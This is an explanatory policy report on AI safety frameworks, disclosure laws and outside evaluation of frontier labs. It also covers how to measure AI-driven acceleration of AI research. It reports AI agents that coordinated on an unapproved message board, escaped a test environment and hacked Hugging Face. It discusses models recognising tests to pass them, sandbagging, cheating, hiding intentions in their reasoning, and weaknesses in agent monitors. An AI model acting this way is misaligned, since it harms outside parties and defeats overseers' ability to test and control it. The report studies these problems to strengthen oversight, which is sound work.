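Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions. In 75 percent of them, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. In its first framework, for example, Anthropic committed to pausing or delaying its work whenever its ability to build models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account.

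The 75 percent figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added. When those are included, just under half of all the changes are weakenings, so the frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall. Counting changes can't settle whether they did, because some commitments matter more than others. A promise to stop training, for example, matters more than several new provisions about committees.

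Under the strict standard, companies failed to identify 70 percent of the weakenings and 52 percent of the strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures are 33 percent and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies therefore mentioned the general subject of a change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but they were less likely to make clear what they had done when they weakened something. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by AI progress accelerating, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. It removed the number and the dates and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

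California's duty to justify material changes has not clearly helped. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent for the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to rule out an effect. A company can justify a revision without listing what it changed, so Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state its direction.

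The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first pass, including on the frameworks of Anthropic and its competitors. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and a sample of the rest. Repeat runs by Claude models agreed closely on which changes were material but less well on whether a company had announced a change or only partly announced it.

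When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the strict rate fell from 67 to 64 percent and the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, so the strict rate is more dependable. Nobody has calculated the same rate for other regulated industries, so it is unclear whether 64 percent is unusual. Readers also can't tell from the rate why a company left something out.

### Accusations that OpenAI broke its own framework

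In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused the company of breaking the framework. The group argued that a model at this level needed safeguards against deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

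OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted it had no definitive test of this ability and had relied on substitutes. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's system card. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

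The timing of the clarification is the most troubling part of OpenAI's defence. A company that can explain its rule in the same document that reports its compliance can change the rule's meaning to fit the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already warned that the law didn't make clear what would count as a violation.

The Midas Project's second accusation, in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework committed OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But the system cards for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6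 Astra gave no tiers.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. That explains how the two documents relate, but not why the tiers were missing. The Midas Project also pointed out that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute is about what it had to publish.

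Neither accusation appears to have led to a penalty or a public case under SB 53. If each of the three releases in the second complaint counted as one violation, the fines would total at most $3 million.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident. The caption of *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

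The suit, which is at an early stage, partly concerns whether OpenAI's public statements were true. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only days later, when Hugging Face told the company.

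The scores in this section could not have exposed a false assurance of that kind, because the researchers scored what companies had written. An outsider would have needed access to OpenAI's test systems and monitoring records to check the assurance.

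## How outsiders check that disclosures are true

Outsiders can check an AI company's statements by reading what it publishes, sending it questions, testing its models, examining its records or working inside its offices. The methods later in this list reveal more, but they depend on the company's cooperation. That cooperation is mostly voluntary in the United States, although Illinois will require an audit from 2028.

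| Method | What it can catch | What it misses | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published reports | Gaps, contradictions and broken promises on paper | False statements that fit everything else the company has published | The reader |
| Sending questions | Facts the company hasn't published | Dangers nobody thought to ask about | The evaluator, but the company can redact its answers |
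| Testing a model from outside | Abilities and bad behaviour that appear during the test | Behaviour that appears only in real use, and models the company keeps to itself | Anyone, once the model is public; before that, the company sets terms |
| Auditing records | Conclusions that the evidence doesn't support | Anything nobody wrote down or handed over | The auditor, usually after the company's redactions |
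| Working inside the company | Unwritten practices and decisions made during training | Whatever a small team lacks the time or permission to examine | The evaluator, usually after the company's redactions |

The Midas Project noticed from published documents alone that OpenAI's system cards lacked the promised risk tiers. Outsiders could ask OpenAI in writing whether it had assigned the tiers privately, and an answer could settle the matter if the company chose to give one.

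### The questions behind the Frontier Risk Report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, relied heavily on written questions for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how they used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without humans knowing.

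Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process at METR, described it on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her team had to decide in advance what argument about risk it wanted to make, then write questions to gather the information that argument needed. Each question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue goals its developers didn't intend. For example, METR asked whether any models could think in "neuralese", internal numerical signals that people can't read, instead of in English. All four companies said they did not use such designs.

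METR's contacts at each company passed the answers to more senior staff. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed them, and METR received what Cotra calls a "Very Official Response". California forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so lying would be legally dangerous. But a lawyer can still trim an answer so that it is true but discloses as little as possible.

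The companies could also redact any information they had supplied. For months, until they finished redacting, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When that group could talk to more researchers, it heard many new considerations and ways of framing the problem. Secrecy had therefore both limited what the public could read and weakened the analysis.

Cotra's main complaint is that METR could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail", which might have exposed dangers nobody had thought of. A friend of hers compared the exercise to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" She would prefer near-total openness but expects the world will probably have to settle for a system based on outside auditors.

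Answers to a questionnaire also go out of date. In the month METR published its report, agents in an OpenAI test environment began sending each other messages in ways the company hadn't expected. By July, agents there had broken into another company's systems. METR had collected its answers months earlier, so they could not have covered any of this.

### Testing a model from outside

Outside testers can check a company's claims about what its model can do by trying the model themselves. If a company claims that its model can't plan a cyberattack and testers get it to plan one, the claim is false. A failed attempt proves less, because more skilled or patient people might succeed.

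Testers still depend on the company for some facts. For instance, they can't easily confirm that the model they received is the one the company will release. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had OpenAI complete an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, thinks that tests of a finished model come too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious damage inside a company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent, which tests of the model alone can't measure.

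On 26 June 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Updates*, its dated list of publications. In July, the model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. But OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a more capable research model that it used only internally. Even thorough tests of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have covered that other model.

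### Models that recognise tests

A company can report its test results honestly and still mislead its readers. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. The comparison is useful only if the model behaves in the tests as it would in real use. But some models recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better during tests.

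Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model would sabotage safety research if it could, so they stage an opportunity for it to do so. Only a model with this tendency ever takes the opportunity. It does so 80 percent of the time if it classifies the situation as real, and never if it detects a test.

If the model can't recognise tests and it passes this one, the chance that it is a saboteur falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent:

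(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

If a saboteur would recognise three tests in four, it would fail only 20 percent of the time, and a pass would lower the chance only to about 8 percent:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08

The company would publish the same clean result in both cases. More tests would help if the model recognised some and missed others at random. Ten passes would then bring the chance down to about 1 percent. But if all ten tests shared the same giveaway, such as an oddly convenient opportunity, the last nine might add almost nothing.

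Evaluators can look for this problem by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped METR determine that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many instances of cheating. Unlike deliberate underperformance, cheating can make a model look more capable than it is.

This method works only if people can read the reasoning and the model isn't hiding anything in it, which is why METR's question about neuralese was important. Training can also make the reasoning misleading, because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out without giving them up. Cotra notes that many companies say they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on this reasoning, but that several have reported training on it by accident. An outsider who sees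 only the finished model would struggle to tell whether that had happened.

### Checking the evidence behind a report

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models, and METR has reviewed several of them with access to unpublished evidence. For a pilot review, METR (2025) received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the full text and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. An outsider with only the public version can see that text has been removed, but can't judge whether the company had a good reason for removing it.

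In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on the risks of using AI to automate AI research in an Anthropic report from February did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about how staff used the company's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

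A reviewer can also accept a company's conclusion but dispute a step in its reasoning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Safety frameworks depend on such thresholds, and a company has an incentive to decide that it hasn't reached them yet.

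Reviews of records miss whatever nobody recorded, and a reviewer may not know which documents a company has left out. METR and Anthropic also agreed on the most important question, whether the August report's models were dangerous. A harder test of the arrangement will come when a reviewer believes a valuable model is too dangerous to use and the company disagrees.

### Evaluators inside the company

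In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, as the first step in his plan to slow AI development. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of the company's training processes and finished models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that they could watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to staff.

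Embedded evaluators avoid some of the problems Cotra had with her questionnaire. Suppose Corvane, the invented company from earlier sections, claims to monitor every AI agent on its internal computers. If METR asked about this in writing, Corvane's lawyers might reply that the company "maintains comprehensive monitoring". An embedded evaluator could compare the list of running agents with the monitoring records, then ask an engineer about any that were missing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building the whole process around specific claims like this one, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove and then report on publicly.

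Anthropic announced its first embedded partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that METR had also begun work. The company was also using SecureBio as an evaluator and holding early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

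METR sent six people to Anthropic, where they have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can't veto their published conclusions. It can still require them to remove some sensitive information.

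METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published three weeks later, showed how much the power to redact matters. Anthropic let METR freely share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

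Anthropic's reason is plausible, since facts about faster research methods would help its rivals. But most readers can't check METR's reasoning, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR is competent and independent.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR comes close to this standard because it runs on donations, though AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic is paying Accenture, however, and a firm that hopes to keep a large contract has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

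Deep access also makes evaluators more tempting targets for theft, because one evaluator could know the secrets of several frontier developers. METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes that nothing sensitive was reached in either incident.

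Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Bank supervisors do similar work but have far more power. They work for a government agency that can demand the bank's records and order it to change its practices, and the bank can't end the arrangement when it dislikes their findings. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, but it publishes its conclusions, while bank supervisors usually keep theirs confidential.

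Even a supervisor with legal powers may not prevent a disaster. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them in time.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up:

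1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

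The fourth layer could help because a board committee that heard directly from the safety team would make internal safety warnings harder to ignore. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that laws might eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture eleven days before the signing, it acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A company could therefore hire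 an undemanding auditor, show it very little and still claim to have complied with the accord.

Reports to a board committee also don't inform the public. A signatory that lied about following the accord might face a lawsuit for deception, much as California is suing OpenAI partly over its public assurances. One that openly stopped following it would probably face only embarrassment.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

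In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. It had turned off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could really do. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents running on these models began communicating with one another, got past the controls, and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes the agents did this while trying to solve the test problems.

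Both OpenAI and a small outside team investigated the incident. The outside team was Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a days-long hack that the agents coordinated on a shared message board OpenAI had not approved. Both sets of findings were published on 26 August, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links to METR's findings beside OpenAI's own.

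Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning, while METR's report did quote the models. With the original words, readers can judge for themselves whether an agent misunderstood its limits or knew that it was breaking them.

OpenAI also changed its interpretation of the attack. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, then later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A company can fix a security problem by containing its models more securely, but if the models will try to break out, it also has to change how it trains them.

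The facts about OpenAI's response are still in dispute. OpenAI says in its technical report that it detected the unexpected behaviour and investigated it, whereas California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI noticed something strange but did not realise how far the agents had gone. The lawsuit may settle the matter, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. METR could see only what OpenAI agreed to show it.

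Investigations like this one also depend on somebody knowing that an incident happened. Hugging Face had been attacked, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident entirely secret. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident of its own. When an AI agent does damage only within its developer's network, there is no outside victim to report it, and outsiders might learn of it only from an embedded evaluator or an employee.

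Monitoring can fail too. In October 2026, METR reported that it and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misalignment.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal facts that an evaluator might not know to ask about. Under California's SB 53, a developer may not punish its risk-management staff for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give staff who use it monthly updates on the company's response.

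An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. This demanding standard helps employees because a company can nearly always find some other reason to dismiss a person.

However, the law protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't protect reports to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR.

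That gap became important on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

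The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides may be partly right. An employee can have a genuine safety concern and still share information carelessly, and a company can enforce a reasonable confidentiality rule more harshly against people who embarrass it. But the uncertainty can do harm because evaluators need candid answers from staff, and an engineer who isn't sure which facts are safe to share with METR will probably share fewer. Companies could reduce this fear by agreeing in writing that staff may answer an approved evaluator's questions freely, and California could add such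 evaluators to the list of people employees may safely report to.

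## Disclosing how AI is used to build AI inside the companies

Most public reporting duties start when a company releases a model, and by then its staff may have been using the model for months. In that time the model can do damage inside the company, as agents in OpenAI's test environment did in July. It can also speed up research on its successor, which leaves outsiders further behind than the delay alone would.

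Suppose a company keeps each new model to itself for six months. If research moves at a steady pace, the public sees technology that is six months old. But if the internal model doubles the pace, the company makes what used to be a year's progress before anyone outside can try that model.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the unreleased models rules out that interpretation and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

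Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has made internal models one of its main concerns. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, ARI (2026) and a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do. They asked for models to be examined more closely, both before companies use them internally and before release.

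### Four kinds of information about internal models

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues wrote the most detailed list of what companies should disclose about internal models. They count a model as internal if it does privileged work such as AI research, even if customers can use it too, so a company couldn't escape the duty to disclose by selling access to the model. They sort the disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weigh the benefits of each against the risks.

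Under capabilities, a company would report what share of its computing power for running models internally goes to models that do privileged work. If that share rises, the company is probably handing more of its research to AI. A model can also do much more with more computing power, so the figure helps outsiders estimate what it can achieve. But rivals would also learn about the company's strategy and might speed up in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a rough or normalized figure and giving the exact one to a regulator, or to an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

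Usage includes the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. If the share is low, a model's mistakes or sabotage could spread far before anyone noticed. Publishing the share might reveal how the company organizes its work, and a low number would attract criticism. The company could instead describe its practice to the public in general terms and give the details to an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues admit that this can't remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it learns, but that is hardly a reason to withhold the information, since the regulator's job is to find such problems.

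For safety mitigations, Charnock and colleagues ask whether the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards, for instance by training a model to fool the system that monitors it. Outsiders can find weaknesses the company missed. David Rein of METR, for example, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But publishing a full description of a monitor would help hackers, and perhaps a misaligned model, evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore want companies to send sensitive material on safeguards through the secure channels that auditors already use. They treat alignment training differently because a company can usually describe it without exposing a specific weakness.

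Governance covers the uses a company prohibits, such as letting a model change its own weights or use a cluster of chips unsupervised. A missing prohibition may show that the company hasn't considered a danger. But a company that must publish its internal problems may stop looking for them, and one with weak rules may defend them by pointing to a rival whose rules are weaker. Charnock and colleagues expect disclosure to press companies to match their most responsible competitor, among other benefits, but they also suggest that outside reviewers could keep their findings confidential. Confidentiality would make companies more willing to cooperate but would weaken that pressure.

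They recognize that companies may not answer every question, so they give priority to four:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond;
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models;
- what safeguards the company uses;
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

The short list of questions leaves out the share of computing power. The list is limited to questions that would put little burden on companies, and this one is commercially sensitive. But the share is probably the best early sign that AI is taking over research, so the list is much less useful for tracking acceleration without it.

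Charnock and colleagues would prefer that companies write a separate report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, rather than add a section to each system card. A system card describes one model, so a company could easily leave out research that contributed to no particular release. If a company's risks were stable, its report could mostly reaffirm the previous safety case, but a large jump in capability would require a full account.

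### What SB 53 already requires

California's SB 53 covers internal use through the safety frameworks that large developers publish and the confidential risk summaries they send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. New York will require similar summaries from January.

California could learn from these summaries about a dangerous internal model before the company releases it. But the statute doesn't list the facts they must contain. A company could describe its assessments without disclosing how much of its research its models do, how long they work alone or how quickly their capabilities are growing.

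The law's definition of catastrophic risk widens this gap because it doesn't mention faster research. If a model doubled the speed of a company's research but seemed unlikely to cause mass casualties or enormous damage directly, the company could reasonably leave the speed-up out of its summary.

The EU's Code of Practice is more specific. Under the code, a company's reports to the AI Office must describe how it has used a model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to address. In recursive self-improvement, AI fully automates AI research, which may set off an explosion in capabilities.

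### ARI's proposal for quarterly filings

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law, would require AI developers to give the government figures on the automation of their AI research. The reports would be modeled on those that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each developer would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how much of its research is automated.

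ARI gives three reasons for treating AI research differently from other risks. Automated research could bring every other danger sooner, perhaps faster than regulators can update their standards. Human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so if a rule comes late, there may be little oversight left to examine. And experts disagree about whether automation will lead to runaway progress or stall, while the companies hold the evidence that could settle the question.

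The duty would apply to any company that had trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because ARI's threshold is based on spending rather than revenue, it would also cover well-funded start-ups with little revenue, which can escape the main penalties in the state laws.

ARI wants the filings to rely on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of research. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also report what share of the AI's output a human had examined.

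Suppose Corvane, the invented company from earlier sections, has 20 engineers who check the changes its AI agents make to its training code. In the first quarter the agents make 2,000 changes a week and the engineers check 1,000 of them, or 50 percent. In the second quarter the agents make 20,000 changes a week and the engineers still check 1,000. Corvane could truthfully announce that its engineers were checking as many changes as before, but its filing would show that the share of changes checked had fallen to 5 percent.

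Corvane could raise the share to 100 percent by telling the engineers to approve everything. Even if they spent an entire 40-hour week reviewing changes, they would have only 2.4 minutes for each one. ARI's definition of meaningful oversight is meant to exclude this kind of approval. Its criteria are whether people can assess the work properly at the speed it arrives, whether they have the information and resources to do so, and whether they can and do intervene before the company builds on it.

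Nearly all of this would stay confidential. The public would get only summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, and periodic government reports that combined the companies' figures. Regulators could inspect a company's records if a filing worried them, and penalize it for lying or failing to keep records. They could not penalize a company for a truthful disclosure alone, which would give it less reason to hide bad news. Disclosure could still hurt a company, though, because it could lead to stricter standards or heavier reporting duties.

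ARI's blueprint combines the filings with restrictions. It would set minimum federal safety standards and let the government order a halt to a dangerous project in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) covered ARI's disclosure plan in October, when a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers. According to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026), the plan aims to give officials a better view of how AI is used to build more AI, a cycle that might be accelerating.

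### Three measures of Anthropic's speed-up

In October, Perrigo (2026) observed in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that AI companies were warning about self-improving AI while working to build it. Some of them have published figures on their progress, but even figures from a single company are hard to interpret.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Its staff separately estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to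 Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

These figures can all be right, because an engineer who writes code eight times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, and much of the code may do little to improve the next model. But a company that could choose its own measure could report an eightfold speedup to investors and a twofold speedup to a regulator.

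Staff surveys give a company the most freedom, because it decides whom to ask and how to word the questions. METR considered the survey in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence. It also criticized the report for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

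METR's own estimate is a twofold speed-up, but Lorica notes that this ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to help from AI. It had unusually good access, including figures on training and interviews with about 15 employees. Even so, METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remain very uncertain about it.

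The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company will consider its progress "dramatically accelerated" when overall capabilities are improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

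In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

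The public statement wasn't false, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader could easily have assumed that the company was well below the threshold when it was very close. By early November, Anthropic warned in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, concluded from that assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

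The choice of baseline alone could determine whether Anthropic crosses its threshold or stays well below it. Suppose a capability index now rises by 20 points a year. If it rose by 10 points a year in one earlier period and 12.5 in another, progress has sped up by a factor of 2 compared with the first period and 1.6 compared with the second.

### Google DeepMind's change of account

In October 2026, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI was writing most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

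In an interview on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He meant that AI was helping people design, train and debug its successors. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, took the interview as confirmation of what many had suspected for months, though Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran without people.

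The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. AI might have started to make a larger difference after October. It might instead have been a major factor in keeping progress steady as gains became harder to find, without speeding it up. Or Kavukcuoglu may have meant how quickly Google released products, which the capability index doesn't measure. Nobody outside Google can tell which explanation is right, because Google built the index, chose how to explain the one score above the trend and decided what to call self-improvement.

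The 88 percent figure similarly groups changes that an engineer mostly wrote with changes for which the engineer typed a single instruction. It could therefore stay the same while AI took over nearly all the work within that group. It also can't be compared with Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code, which measures how much code engineers produce, not how much help they need.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

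On 22 November, OpenAI published a record of its base models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower number is better. For each token, one takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct token)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the loss to 0.69.

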